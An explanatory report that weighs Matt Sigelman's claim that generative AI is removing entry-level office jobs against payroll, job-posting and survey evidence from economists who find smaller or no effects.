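# Matt Sigelman's claims about AI and entry-level jobs, and the economists' evidence for and against them

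## What Sigelman claims about AI and entry-level jobs

Matt Sigelman is president of the Burning Glass Institute, an American nonprofit that studies how people find work and advance in it. Since 2025, he and his co-authors have argued that generative AI is removing the simple tasks that office careers start with, so employers hire fewer beginners. Economists disagree about whether this has happened on a significant scale yet, and about how much of young graduates' trouble in the job market comes from AI.

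In March 2026, unemployment was 5.6% among people aged 22 to 27 with a bachelor's degree, 4.2% among all workers and 3.1% among all college graduates, according to Federal Reserve Bank of New York data in University of Minnesota Duluth's *You've got your degree*. Young graduates rarely had a higher rate than all workers before 2022, but they have had one since. The gap has not clearly grown recently. A year earlier, the rates were 5.8% for young graduates and 4.2% for all workers, a gap that Marketplace's *Why a college diploma no longer guarantees success* (2025) described as the largest in over 30 years outside the pandemic.

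Sigelman's background is in building labor-market data rather than academic economics. After working at McKinsey and Capital One, he spent two decades as chief executive and then chairman of the company now called Lightcast, which gathers online job advertisements and sorts them by the skills and credentials that employers ask for. He founded the Burning Glass Institute about five years ago. Its staff have since assembled the career histories of around 65 million US workers, he told Molly Galvin in *The Key Lever for Increasing the Productivity of our Workforce Is Learning*, an interview in *Issues in Science and Technology* (spring 2026). Its reports also cover subjects other than AI, including internships, credentials and which companies promote their staff.

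His background matters because much of the dispute is about what to count. Job-posting data count advertised vacancies. They show in detail what employers want, including years of experience, but not whether they hire anyone. Payroll data record the people employers actually pay, and here they come mainly from the payroll company ADP. Survey data come from asking households. The official unemployment rate is based on one such survey, the monthly Current Population Survey (CPS), and covers only people who have no work and are looking for some. A graduate who is serving coffee therefore counts as employed, though economists call that graduate underemployed. Equitable Growth's *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* (2026) calls working out exactly who is unemployed "surprisingly difficult", and the CPS reaches few young graduates in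 any one month. Sigelman considers surveys too slow and too coarse for making policy. The postings he prefers can establish that employers are asking for experience, but not that beginners went unhired.

The distinction between cyclical and structural change matters throughout this report. A cyclical change comes from the business cycle or interest rates and should fade when conditions improve. A structural change is a lasting change in what employers need, which a recovery would not reverse. The class of 2028 may be fine if the weak market for beginners is cyclical, but if it is structural, colleges and employers will have to find another way to turn novices into experts.

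### How AI would remove the first rung

Sigelman had the outline of his argument by 2024. In his slides for a talk in Estonia that year, *Preparing for the Human Economy* (Sigelman, 2024), he predicted that generative AI would pull out "the bottom rungs of career ladders" in many roles, and asked how students can prepare to start their careers in the middle. This counts somewhat in his favor, because he made the prediction before most of the evidence came in. It also means that he and his colleagues already had a theory when they examined the later data.

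Sigelman told Galvin that a worker in an industrial-era job might perform only one or two tasks, so a machine that could do those tasks could do the whole job. Office jobs combine many tasks, so software can take over several of them without eliminating the job, and the worker spends the freed time on other things. In *The Shifting Career Ladder*, a 2026 newsletter interview, he told Nafez that the jobs with the most automation also have the most augmentation (AI helping a worker do more), with a correlation of 0.87 between the two. On this view, AI mostly changes how people work and only sometimes puts them out of work.

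How much a beginner has to learn depends on the job. A bus driver is about as productive after three weeks as after 30 years, while a data scientist keeps improving for a long time, and an expert is far more productive than a beginner. Employers in fields like data science have traditionally hired graduates for their capacity to learn, given them simple tasks, and moved them on to harder ones as they became proficient. Conversable Economist's *The job market for recent college graduates* (2026) lists such simple tasks as taking minutes, passing on messages, setting up Zoom meetings, and drafting PowerPoint slides.

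Those tasks taught the graduate while giving the employer useful work in return for the salary. Sigelman says they are also "exactly the things that AI does really well". Once software drafts the slides, an employer who hires a novice pays for training and gets little back in the meantime, so it is tempted to hire one experienced person who can use the software instead. Graduates then need to know at 22 what their predecessors could put off learning until 27. Employers face a problem later, because today's experts began as beginners. If every firm hires only experts, Sigelman expects a "drought" of them.

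That last step involves a familiar incentive problem, in which each firm saves money by leaving the training to others and all of them face the shortage years later. This can happen even if employers understand their own interests, which makes the mechanism more plausible than it might look at first.

Sigelman developed the idea at length with Joseph Fuller, a professor of management practice at Harvard Business School, and others in a July 2025 report, *The Expertise Upheaval* (Sigelman, Fuller and colleagues, 2025). Fuller gave a numerical example in an interview with Charter, a publication about the workplace. He said that at one professional services firm, AI could automate or assist with 40% to 45% of the hours that entry-level analysts work. A firm that used to hire 200 analysts, in the hope of finding the one who would rise exceptionally fast, would now hire 110 and might well miss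 that person. This calculation assumes that the firm sells no more work than before. If cheaper analysis brought in more clients, the firm could need 150 analysts, or the full 200. The mechanism alone doesn't determine how many analysts the firm would hire, so the idea has to be tested against employment data.

Sigelman also argues that AI should let more people into occupations where the barrier to entry is hard technical knowledge, though this claim gets far less attention. His slides use the database architect as an example of these occupations and the marketing specialist as an example of those where entry narrows. Fuller's example is a contract lawyer. If an AI system can apply contract law and draw on every contract the company ever signed, the applicant with the top grade in the contracts course loses some of their advantage, and the company can choose someone who writes better or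 speaks another language.

More jobs would become easier to enter than harder. According to Charter, the two effects together could touch nearly 50 million US jobs. Fuller estimates that occupations where entry would narrow dangerously make up about 12% of the economy, or roughly 18 million jobs, which leaves some 30 million where entry would get easier. These totals make the outlook for graduates look better than it is, however. According to two machine-written summaries of the report, which Boston published in *Using AI to Review a Paper*, the jobs that would become harder to enter pay 28% more on average than those that would become easier, and are 51% more likely to require a degree.

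### The 2025 report: "structural—not cyclical"

*The Expertise Upheaval* is largely a forecast, while a second report from the same month, *No Country for Young Grads* (Levanon, Sigelman and colleagues, 2025), is about the present. In it, Sigelman and four colleagues, including the institute's chief economist, Gad Levanon, argue that a bachelor's degree is no longer a reliable path to professional work, and that the causes are "structural—not cyclical". Sigelman made the same point in a statement reproduced in Rattler Nation's *Young college grads face rising unemployment, underemployment* (2025): "This isn’t about a weak economy—this is structural."

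That word rests on a comparison between groups. Unemployment among college graduates aged 20 to 24 rose from 5.2% in 2018–19 to 6.2% in the two years to June 2025. Over about the same period, it held steady for high school graduates and fell for people with career-focused associate degrees. The argument is that a weak economy should hurt everybody, and usually hurts the less educated most, so if only college graduates are losing ground, something must have changed in the work they do. This inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because a slowdown can also fall mainly on the industries that hire graduates, such as technology and finance.

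Levanon and colleagues name four drivers, and the evidence for them is of very uneven quality.

The first is the loss of junior tasks to AI. Here the support comes from postings. MyPerfectResume, a company that sells résumé software, relays the institute's figures for the share of advertisements that ask for three years' experience or less:

| Field | 2018 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 43% | 28% |
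| Data analysis | 35% | 22% |
| Consulting | 41% | 26% |

In each field the share fell by more than a third, and these are fields where one would expect AI to have an effect. But ChatGPT appeared only in November 2022, and we can't tell from figures for 2018 and 2024 alone how much of the fall came before it. A share can also drop because employers advertise more senior jobs while the number of junior ones stays the same. And employers may ask for more experience when applicants are plentiful and less when they are scarce, which would make part of the fall cyclical after all.

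The second driver is a habit of lean staffing and cautious hiring that employers developed after the pandemic. The evidence for it is weaker. On EdTech's *Many explanations are making premature analysis on recent grad unemployment* criticizes the 2025 report for relying heavily on employers' anecdotes, such as those about managers who avoid hiring from Generation Z. Such anecdotes are a fair guide to what managers think, but they do not measure how many beginners went without a job as a result.

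The third driver is AI again, this time as an "accelerant" of changes already under way. This overlaps with the first driver, so it is hard to say what separate data could support it. On EdTech's main objection is that graduates began to lose ground in the late 2010s, well before employers had generative AI. On EdTech also cites the Yale Budget Lab's finding that recent shifts in the mix of occupations are unrelated to AI exposure. The accelerant claim is compatible with the earlier start, because an accelerant speeds up a decline that began for other reasons. But then AI explains only the extra speed, and the report would need to show that the decline got faster after 2022.

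The fourth driver is a "graduate glut". In BambooHR's *The first step in the career ladder has vanished*, Levanon says the number of young workers with degrees is growing faster than the demand for jobs that require one. Sigelman told Marketplace that managers have come to see a degree as "a minimum ticket to ride", so a diploma no longer sets anyone apart. The supporting figure is that 52% of the class of 2023 were underemployed a year after graduating, but a figure for one class doesn't show whether underemployment has risen. Both this driver and lean staffing would operate without AI, so about half of the 2025 report is not about AI.

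Levanon also offers an explanation involving AI, but it differs from Sigelman's. In the BambooHR interview, he says employers see no reason to invest in a new graduate today because they expect AI to automate many jobs soon. In Sigelman's account, employers already have the software and find that it does the junior work. If Levanon is right, hiring could fall even at firms that have barely adopted AI, and it could recover if their forecast turned out wrong. A study limited to job losses at firms that use AI heavily might detect the effect Sigelman describes but would miss the one Levanon describes.

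On EdTech concluded that the institute is probably right about the medium term but premature about the present. That seems about right for 2025. The job-posting figures are consistent with the AI explanation, but also with several others.

The institute has since continued to describe the decline as structural. Burning Glass Institute's *For Young New York Job Hunters, Entry-Level Roles Are Vanishing* (2026), a note on a Bloomberg article, treats a fall of about 37% in New York's entry-level postings between 2022 and 2024 as evidence of a structural shift "rather than a temporary downturn". But 2022 was near the top of the post-pandemic hiring boom, and almost any series that starts there goes down. Burning Glass Institute and NPower's *Redesigning Early-Career Tech Pathways in the Age of AI* (2026), a synthesis of roundtables with employers, takes a similar view. It gives the claim that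 entry-level tech roles are "among the first pressure points" as one reason for undertaking the project, so the claim is a premise of the work and adds no new evidence.

### The 2026 report: 1.5 million missing jobs

In November 2026 the institute published *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges* with RAISE US, broadening its main claim from who gets hired to how many office jobs exist. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), an Axios article, reported that the US economy has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs and would have about 33.4 million if growth had continued at its 2005–19 pace. "The missing workers aren't being laid off," the researchers wrote. "They're not being hired in the first place."

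RAISE US is a new organization with a stake in the subject. Gina Raimondo, a Democrat and former commerce secretary, and Eric Holcomb, a Republican and former governor of Indiana, launched it in June 2026 to retrain workers for an economy with AI. It began with more than $500 million, according to the Associated Press's *AI is plowing through the workplace* (2026), and its anchor partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation and Bank of America. In all, more than two dozen large companies and philanthropies support it, according to the Rockefeller Foundation's *Gina Raimondo and Eric Holcomb Launch RAISE US* (2026). It is not obvious which way this might tilt the research. An organization that exists to help workers through an AI transition has a reason to find that one is happening, while companies that sell AI have little to gain from being blamed for missing jobs.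 But those companies do gain if people think their products are powerful enough to have that effect.

The figure of 1.5 million depends on the choice of trend, because one of the two numbers behind it is a projection. Suppose white-collar employment had been due to grow a quarter of a percentage point a year more slowly after 2019, perhaps because the working-age population was growing more slowly. Over the 6.75 years from the end of 2019 to the autumn of 2026, that would lower the projected 33.4 million jobs by about 1.7%, or 0.56 million, and the gap would shrink from 1.5 million to 0.94 million. Removing the gap altogether would require a much larger revision, of about 0.7 points a year. So a reasonable choice of trend probably doesn't eliminate the shortfall, but it can remove more than a third of it.

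White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. This figure is more reliable than the 1.5 million shortfall because it doesn't depend on projecting a trend. The fall accounts for nearly half of that shortfall, and the remainder is growth that the old trend would have added to the April 2023 level. A 2% fall over three and a half years is modest, but it is unusual enough for office work to shrink while other work expands that the fall needs explaining. The timing doesn't single out AI as the cause. In the spring of 2023, ChatGPT was a few months old, and employers were also facing sharply higher interest rates and cutting staff they had hired in the boom.

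The third set of figures, on postings, is the evidence closest to Sigelman's mechanism. In industries where AI use is widespread, the entry-level share of postings in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its 2021–26 average. Across the broader economy it hardly moved. The theory predicts this contrast, and a general slump would explain it less well, since a slump would presumably have lowered the share elsewhere too. The drop is modest. If entry-level jobs had averaged 30% of an industry's postings, it would leave them at 27.6% to 29.1%.

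These smaller drops aren't comparable with the falls of more than a third in the 2025 figures, so they don't by themselves show that Sigelman has retreated from his earlier claim. The 2025 figures cover three selected fields and compare one year with another. The newer ones cover whole industries, where junior analysts and programmers are counted with many other workers, and they measure the drop from an average that includes the recent low years, which makes it look smaller. That average also includes the boom of 2021 and 2022, when employers short of staff may have been unusually willing to hire beginners, which would make the drop look larger. Without the yearly figures, one can't tell which effect is greater.

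The authors have also become more careful about causes. The institute's summary of the 2025 report ruled out a cyclical explanation. In 2026, Irwin and Brown write, the researchers caution that AI may not fully explain the missing jobs, and that higher interest rates and the unwinding of pandemic-era hiring may be contributing. They also treat the pandemic differently. In 2025 its legacy was a lasting habit of lean staffing, which counted as structural, whereas an unwinding of excess hiring is a temporary, one-time correction.

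Sigelman's position has been steadier than the headlines, at least on the number of jobs. In the spring of 2026 he told Galvin that "so far, there is little evidence of big drops in employment". In the same interview he said that many knowledge occupations were shifting significantly from entry-level hiring toward more expert talent, which he called an empirical finding, not speculation. Both statements can be true, since a firm can replace two novices with two veterans and employ as many people as before. The November report goes further than his statement about employment. When Sigelman discussed the report on NPR, *AI is making it hard for young people to find work* (Martin, 2026) gave the summary that AI is "already squeezing the job market for young jobseekers". The posting data give some support to that claim. The 1.5 million figure supports it less, because it covers office workers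 of every age without showing which ages are affected, and a shortage of office jobs could fall on 50-year-olds as easily as on 22-year-olds.

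## Evidence that AI is reducing early-career employment

Payroll records can show how employment has changed for each age group. In the best-known study of these records, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) reported that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most AI-exposed occupations had fallen 16% since late 2022, relative to the same age group in the least exposed occupations. They found no such decline for experienced workers. This is probably the strongest evidence for Sigelman's view, though their August 2026 revision of the paper complicates it.

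### Comparing workers inside the same firm

Brynjolfsson and colleagues used records from ADP, which runs payroll for US employers that together have more than 25 million workers. They limited their sample to full-time employees of firms that appeared in the records every month from January 2021. The sample has 3.5 to 5 million people a month, including at least 250,000 aged 22 to 25, whereas the Current Population Survey reaches about 50,000 employed people of all ages. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, using published ratings of how much of each occupation's work a large language model could do or speed up. The most exposed fifth includes accountants, software developers and customer service representatives, and the least exposed includes plumbers, cleaners and warehouse laborers.

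In simple counts, employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 was nearly 20% below its late-2022 peak by September 2025, while employment of older developers had grown. Customer service followed a similar pattern. Among health aides, whose occupation is among the fifth least exposed to AI, employment grew faster for the youngest workers than for older ones.

These counts could just reflect where young people work. If young programmers cluster in the firms that suffer most from high interest rates, their numbers will fall regardless of AI. The authors therefore compared workers of the same age, in the same firm and month, who were more and less exposed to AI. Suppose a bank employed 100 young bookkeepers and 100 young cleaners in 2022, and employs 90 bookkeepers and 107 cleaners three years later. The relative decline is 16%, because 90 is 16% less than 107, although only ten bookkeeping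 jobs have gone. If the bank had instead cut both groups by a tenth because it was in trouble, the relative decline would have been zero.

The comparison thus rules out causes that affect all of a firm's young staff equally, such as a lost client or a general hiring freeze, but not causes specific to certain occupations. A bank that hired too many programmers during the pandemic boom would later cut programmers and keep its cleaners, and the result would look like an effect of AI. To check, the researchers repeated their simpler counts without computer occupations, and again without technology firms, and the pattern barely changed. The within-firm test also leaves out small employers, since it included only firms with at least ten workers aged 22 to 25 in every month.

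### A wider gap, but a weaker test

The first version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, from August 2025, put the relative decline at 13%, and the November version put it at 16%. The August 2026 version (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), with data to June 2026, put it at 19%, but this figure isn't comparable with the earlier two. The earlier versions led with a within-firm estimate, while the latest leads with a comparison of total employment across the whole sample. Employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew about 10% in the other three, which is a relative decline of 19% (from 110 to 89). On this measure the gap was 15% in July 2025, so it has widened.

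The within-firm estimate has shrunk for the most exposed group. The authors improved the matching of job titles to occupations and, where they could, filled in missing titles (about 30% of the sample) from each worker's own record. The table shows the declines under the August 2025 rules for which firms qualify. The declines are in log points, which are close to percentages at this size.

| Occupations, workers aged 22–25 | August 2025 version | August 2026 version |
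|---|---|---|
| Most exposed fifth | 11.7 | 5.3 (not statistically significant) |
| Second most exposed fifth | 10.5 | 12.8 |

Looser rules, which include smaller firms, give 6.8 and 11.3, both statistically significant. The November estimate was 15 log points, which converts to a fall of about 14%, not 16%. The estimate for the most exposed occupations has since more than halved, so the 16% figure is out of date. The decline in the next group has held up, which is a slight problem for the theory, since the most exposed jobs should decline most, but the difference between the two groups may only be noise.

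In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, their summary of the revision, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) concede that this sensitivity "raises legitimate questions" about how much AI is responsible. They call the whole pattern descriptive, not causal. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab tracks the gap on its *Canaries dashboard*, updated monthly.

### Fewer hires, and mainly of the young

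The payroll data match Sigelman's account closely on two points. First, young workers are missing out on jobs more than losing them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that since 2022, young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI have left their employers less often than before, and that this drop was at least as large as in the least exposed occupations. The employment gap between the two groups therefore came from differences in hiring. Second, in the two most exposed fifths of occupations, employment grew by about 10% among people aged 35 to 49 but fell by 11% in the youngest group. Employers who were replacing inexperienced workers with experienced ones would produce this pattern. But any hiring slowdown spares people who already have jobs, so the age pattern alone doesn't identify AI as the cause.

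The difference between occupations where AI automates tasks and those where it assists workers is better evidence of AI's role. Anthropic publishes data on how people use its AI model, Claude, distinguishing conversations in which a user hands over a task (automation) from those in which the user works through it with Claude, learns from Claude or asks it to check something (assistance). Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment growth among 22-to-25-year-olds was about 10 percentage points lower in occupations that were one standard deviation higher on automation. The gap was about 4 points for ages 26 to 30 and close to zero for workers over 40. Assistance had no clear relation to young workers' employment and a slightly positive relation to employment among workers over 40. Higher interest rates, for example, wouldn't obviously produce this pattern.

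The measure is rough, however. It covers the users of one company's model, and both chief executives and general repair workers rank among the most "assisted" occupations. It is also hard to reconcile with Sigelman's claim that the jobs with the most automation also have the most augmentation. If the two were that closely correlated, a regression could hardly separate their effects, so he and the Stanford economists are presumably measuring different things.

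The researchers also tested an idea close to Sigelman's, that AI replaces knowledge people can get from books and helps those who have learned by practice. Employment of young workers grew more slowly in occupations that rely on formal, written knowledge, and employment of older workers grew faster in occupations that rely on experience. The first result is no longer statistically significant after adjusting for the share of workers with degrees in each occupation.

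Pay has changed much less than employment. Base pay changed similarly in occupations more and less exposed to AI, and starting pay for young hires had no obvious relation to exposure. Base pay leaves out bonuses and shares, which matter most in highly paid office jobs.

The payroll data give less support to Sigelman's claim that job prospects have worsened for graduates in particular. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that in occupations where more than 70% of workers have degrees, employment trends differed only modestly between jobs more and less exposed to AI. In occupations where fewer than 30% have degrees, employment fell in the most exposed jobs and grew in the least exposed, and the gap extended to workers as old as 30. AI exposure therefore seems to matter at least as much in jobs that few graduates take as in the consulting and data jobs featured in the institute's 2025 report.

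Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation also halves the main result, from 18 percentage points to 9. The paper gives two possible explanations. AI may be best at what colleges teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's real effect. Or the job market for graduates may have weakened for other reasons, in which case the smaller figure is the better estimate.

Total employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the sample fell by only 1.9%, much less than the 19% relative decline, because growth in less exposed occupations made up for most of the jobs lost in more exposed ones.

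The ADP sample also overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations. In the American Community Survey, a large annual household survey, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers from 2022 to 2024 is only 2 percentage points, and the margin of error includes zero. The gap in the ADP data for the same period is 13 points. Within professional, information and financial services, though, the two gaps are close, at 21 and 23 points. Sigelman mostly talks about those industries, so the mismatch weakens his claim less than it weakens claims about young workers in general.

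### Firms that adopt AI

Exposure ratings measure what AI could do in an occupation, not whether anyone uses it. In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, Harvard economists Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) came closer to measuring use by comparing firms that adopt generative AI with firms that don't. Their first version used résumés and job postings covering nearly 62 million workers at 285,000 firms, and a May 2026 revision covers about 65 million workers. They count a firm as an adopter if it has advertised at least one job for someone to build generative AI into its operations. By March 2025, 10,433 firms had done so, making up under 4% of the firms studied but employing about 16% of the workers.

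From 2015 to 2022, junior employment moved in parallel at adopters and other firms. In early 2023 it began to fall at the adopters, and after six quarters it was down about 9% relative to the other firms. Senior employment had been growing faster at the adopters since 2015 and continued to do so. Hosseini and Lichtinger also compared juniors with seniors inside the same firm at the same time, and again found a decline of about 9%. As in the payroll data, the cause was slower hiring, and juniors at adopting firms became less likely to leave.

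Of these studies, this one comes closest to measuring what Sigelman describes, because it classifies people by the seniority of their position, not their age. It also tests his mechanism directly, using a language model to match job advertisements to standard lists of tasks. After 2023, tasks that AI can do became less likely to appear in adopters' advertisements for junior jobs, with no similar change in those for senior jobs. The institute's own figures on years of experience can't show this, because they measure what employers ask of applicants, not the tasks the job involves.

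The effect is smaller nationally. If adopters employ about 16% of juniors, the same as their share of all workers, a 9% decline in their junior employment removes about 1.4% of junior jobs nationwide. Some of those juniors may also have found work at other firms. But many firms whose staff use AI never advertise for a specialist, and the study counts them as non-adopters, which would make the measured effect too small.

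The timing is also hard to explain, because junior hiring fell within months of ChatGPT's release, before most firms could have automated much. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that employers stopped hiring for jobs they expected AI to do soon, though they can't test this with their data. This explanation is closer to Levanon's than to Sigelman's. The early decline could also have a cause other than AI.

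Junior hiring might recover in time even if AI does everything employers expect of it. Friebel, Huang and colleagues (2026) reach this conclusion with a mathematical model in *Pyramids, Diamonds, and Oscillations*. One of the five authors is affiliated with the Burning Glass Institute. Each firm in the model has a fixed number of tasks, and juniors who work on them may become seniors. When AI makes seniors more productive, they can cover more of the work, so firms stop hiring juniors. Later, some seniors leave and too few juniors are ready to replace them, so firms have to hire juniors again. In the long run, the ratio of juniors to seniors depends on how fast juniors learn and how often people leave. Higher productivity changes neither, so the ratio returns to its old level.

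The ratio falls permanently only if AI helps juniors learn faster, since firms then need fewer trainees to replace each departing senior. That is nearly the opposite of Sigelman's worry that AI takes away the work beginners learn from. The model supports his prediction of a shortage of experts, but the shortage eventually ends without intervention. The losses fall on people who happen to graduate during the freeze.

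### New jobs and new graduates

In *Labor market impacts of AI*, Anthropic economists Massenkoff and McCrory (2026) found a weaker version of the same pattern. Their measure of exposure combines what language models could do with what people use Claude for. They found no effect on unemployment in the most exposed occupations, but a relative decline of about 14% in the rate at which people aged 22 to 25 started jobs in them. The decline is only just statistically significant. They note that young people may instead have stayed in their existing jobs or moved into other fields, and that surveys record job changes imperfectly. TechInformed reported that, three days after publication, Anthropic corrected a chart in which the labels for the exposed and unexposed groups were swapped.

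Anthropic's finding supports Sigelman on hiring, but it seems to conflict with his emphasis on rising graduate unemployment. The conflict may be smaller than it looks, because official statistics assign unemployed people to the occupation of their last job, so a graduate who has never had a job doesn't appear in any occupation's rate. Anthropic sells AI, so it isn't a disinterested source. Its usage data also underlie the Stanford result on automation, so the two findings aren't fully independent.

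*Graduating Into Disruption*, a study of college majors, comes closest to addressing Sigelman's claim about graduates. Orr, Tucker and Warren (2026) rated each major's exposure to AI by the jobs its earlier graduates took and the tasks AI could do in those jobs. In the version the Census Bureau released in September 2026, they linked graduation records to employment and earnings records, so they could follow graduates into any job, including café work that studies of particular occupations miss.

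After ChatGPT appeared, graduates of the most exposed majors became less likely to have any job in the quarter after graduation, and their earnings fell substantially relative to graduates of less exposed majors. More of them worked in shops, hotels and restaurants, and fewer in information and professional services. The fall in earnings is consistent with the steady base pay in the ADP data, because a firm can keep paying its junior analysts the same salary while hiring fewer of them, and the graduates it turns away earn less elsewhere.

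The study compares graduates with other graduates, so it can't show whether degrees in general have lost value. It is evidence against a general glut of graduates being the whole explanation, because a glut spread evenly across majors wouldn't do the most harm to graduates in the majors most exposed to AI. But a glut concentrated in those majors could still explain why their graduates were hurt most.

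Hill (2026) writes in *A Clearer Picture of AI and the College Job Market* that the study has made him think it "increasingly likely" that AI is adding to the trouble of early-career workers. His newsletter, On EdTech, had called the institute's 2025 report premature. He also notes that earnings in the most exposed majors had begun to weaken, and technology firms had begun cutting back, before ChatGPT. The losses shrink as graduates get further from college and change jobs, so for many of them entry-level jobs seem to have been harder to get rather than unavailable. The most exposed group, however, doesn't fully recover within the period studied.

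## Evidence that AI has had little effect on overall employment

Economists who look at the whole labor market have mostly found little sign that AI has affected it, and even researchers who think AI is hurting young workers tend to agree. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which publishes the payroll findings on young workers, lists as the first of its main facts that there has been no widespread job displacement. SIEPR, an economic policy institute also at Stanford, concluded in July 2026 that AI had probably had only a small effect on total employment so far, but might explain part of the tough job market for recent graduates.

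### The mix of occupations

The best-known work finding little effect comes from the Budget Lab at Yale University. Martha Gimbel, Molly Kinder and their colleagues published their first analysis on October 1, 2025, according to Datamation's *AI Hasn’t Dented US Jobs, Yale Budget Lab Study Finds* (2025). They reasoned in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse* that if AI were automating jobs at scale, fewer people would be working in the jobs it can do best.

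Their first test uses a dissimilarity index to measure how fast the mix of occupations is changing. The index compares each occupation's share of workers in a starting month with its share in a later month. Half the sum of the changes, ignoring plus and minus signs, is the percentage of workers who would have to switch occupations to restore the original mix. If clerks fell from 10% of workers to 8% while nurses rose from 10% to 12%, the index would be 2%. The researchers calculated it for the 33 months after ChatGPT's release and for similar periods after the arrival of computers and the internet. The mix changed slightly faster in the ChatGPT period, but the faster change began before ChatGPT existed.

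They also sorted jobs into high, medium and low AI exposure, and found that each group's share of workers had barely changed. They then checked whether unemployed people increasingly came from exposed jobs, and saw no such pattern. A year later, the Lab's update of October 14, 2026 similarly found no connection between its measures of AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

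The Lab's last test would miss workers who lose their jobs and stop looking for work. *AI and Jobs* (2025), from the Economic Innovation Group (EIG), a Washington think tank, looked for them directly. It found that the workers most exposed to AI were the least likely to have left the labor force a year later, and that the rate at which they left had been roughly flat since 2022.

This is good evidence against mass displacement. But computers and the internet took decades to change office work, so a similar pace in AI's first three years is weak evidence of how large the change will eventually be. The Yale researchers also found little correlation between the jobs AI could help with and those in which people actually used Claude. If exposure ratings identify the wrong jobs, averages based on them could hide part of a real effect.

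A bigger problem for testing Sigelman's argument is that the index ignores seniority, so it stays the same when a bank replaces junior analysts with senior ones. The check on unemployed people also leaves out graduates who have never had a job.

The Lab's researchers leave open whether AI has hurt early-career workers. In the Brookings article, they say their results are compatible with new evidence that AI may be adding to unemployment among these workers, but could also fit a weakening labor market that hurts the same people. They compare their method to one that might miss a small fire on the stove but would notice if the house were burning down.

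### Recent graduates in the summer of 2026

In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (2026), Robert Fairlie and Jane Wu, economists at the University of California, Los Angeles, used the Current Population Survey to look for an effect of AI on people aged 22 to 25 who have left school and whose highest degree is a bachelor's. They chose June, July and August of 2026 because new graduates enter the job market then, and because 2026 might be the first year in which enough firms used AI for the effect to show. Unemployment in this group is usually nearly two percentage points higher in summer than in the rest of the year, so they compared 2026 only with earlier summers.

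The unemployment rate for recent college graduates was not unusually high in the summer of 2026. It was 7.3%, compared with 6.3% in 2022 and 7.8% in 2024, according to TechSpot's *The AI job apocalypse hasn't hit recent college grads, at least not* (2026).

A steady rate could still hide an effect of AI if the economy had otherwise improved. Fairlie and Wu therefore compared the change for recent graduates with the changes for graduates aged 30 to 49 and for young people without degrees. Neither comparison showed a statistically significant rise. They then widened the definition of unemployment to include graduates who want a job but aren't actively looking, whom they call the "sidelined unemployed". This added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but the rate still didn't increase significantly in 2026. The only positive relationship they report is with jobs that people can do remotely.

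They could have missed an effect smaller than the survey's margin of error. If the survey reaches 1,000 of these graduates in the labor force each month, and the answers from the three summer months are independent, the margin on the difference between two summers would be about 1.3 percentage points. But the survey interviews many of the same people in consecutive months, which widens the margin. It would be 2.3 points if the second and third months added no new information. Pooling several earlier summers narrows the margin, while subtracting the change in a comparison group widens it.

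An effect that matters a lot to graduates could fall within that margin. If half of them would normally work in exposed occupations, a tenth of those jobs disappeared, and a quarter of the people who missed out became unemployed while the rest found other work, their unemployment rate would rise by 1.25 percentage points. So the study is good evidence against a collapse in the market for graduates, but it can't rule out a decline in junior hiring as large as the payroll data suggest.

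The results also depend on who is studied. Underemployed graduates count as employed, and graduates who go on to graduate school leave the sample. Young people without degrees may be a poor comparison group, because in the payroll data AI exposure seemed to matter at least as much in jobs that few graduates take, such as customer service. If AI is hurting both groups, the difference between them will understate the harm. Comparing young graduates with older ones avoids this problem, provided AI isn't hurting experienced workers too.

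The Economic Policy Institute, a left-leaning think tank, made a similar comparison with a full year of data. EPI's *Class of 2026* scores each occupation's exposure to AI, with the average occupation at zero. Young graduates average 1.00 and young people without degrees average −0.61, so AI should hurt the graduates much more. Yet unemployment rose by similar amounts for both groups over the previous two to three years. EPI concludes that AI is probably not the cause of the weakening job market.

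This result depends on the dates and the measure used. EIG's *AI and Young-adult Jobs* found that over two years, unemployment had risen more among recent graduates than among young people without degrees. But it mainly argues that the unemployment rate alone is misleading, because it also depends on how many people are looking for work. If people in a group stop looking, the group's unemployment rate can hold steady while the share with jobs falls. EPI partly answers this objection with its finding that the share of people with jobs had also followed similar trends in the two groups.

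EPI also reports that 85% of young graduates work in broad occupational groups that have grown since 2023. Professional jobs, for example, grew 3.1%, and management, business and financial jobs grew 4.9%. But these growth figures count workers of all ages, so they would be the same even if all the new jobs had gone to experienced workers.

### What workers' records and employers' answers show

Anders Humlum of the University of Chicago and his co-author Emilie Vestergaard matched 2023 and 2024 surveys of about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI with government records of their earnings. They found that using chatbots had essentially no effect on earnings or hours. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise cites national studies from Denmark and the United States that find no discernible relationship between AI and overall employment.

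Records of actual AI use are an advantage over exposure ratings. But data on the pay and hours of employed people don't show who failed to get a job, and the Danish surveys came before companies had AI agents that could carry out long tasks on their own.

Humlum also argued, in NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), that if AI were replacing beginners, companies that rely heavily on it should be hiring fewer people. He pointed to a study of more than 21,000 US firms from early 2021 to early 2026 by the financial software company Ramp and the workforce data company Revelio Labs. At the firms that invested most in AI, the number of entry-level employees grew 12% in the two years after adoption.

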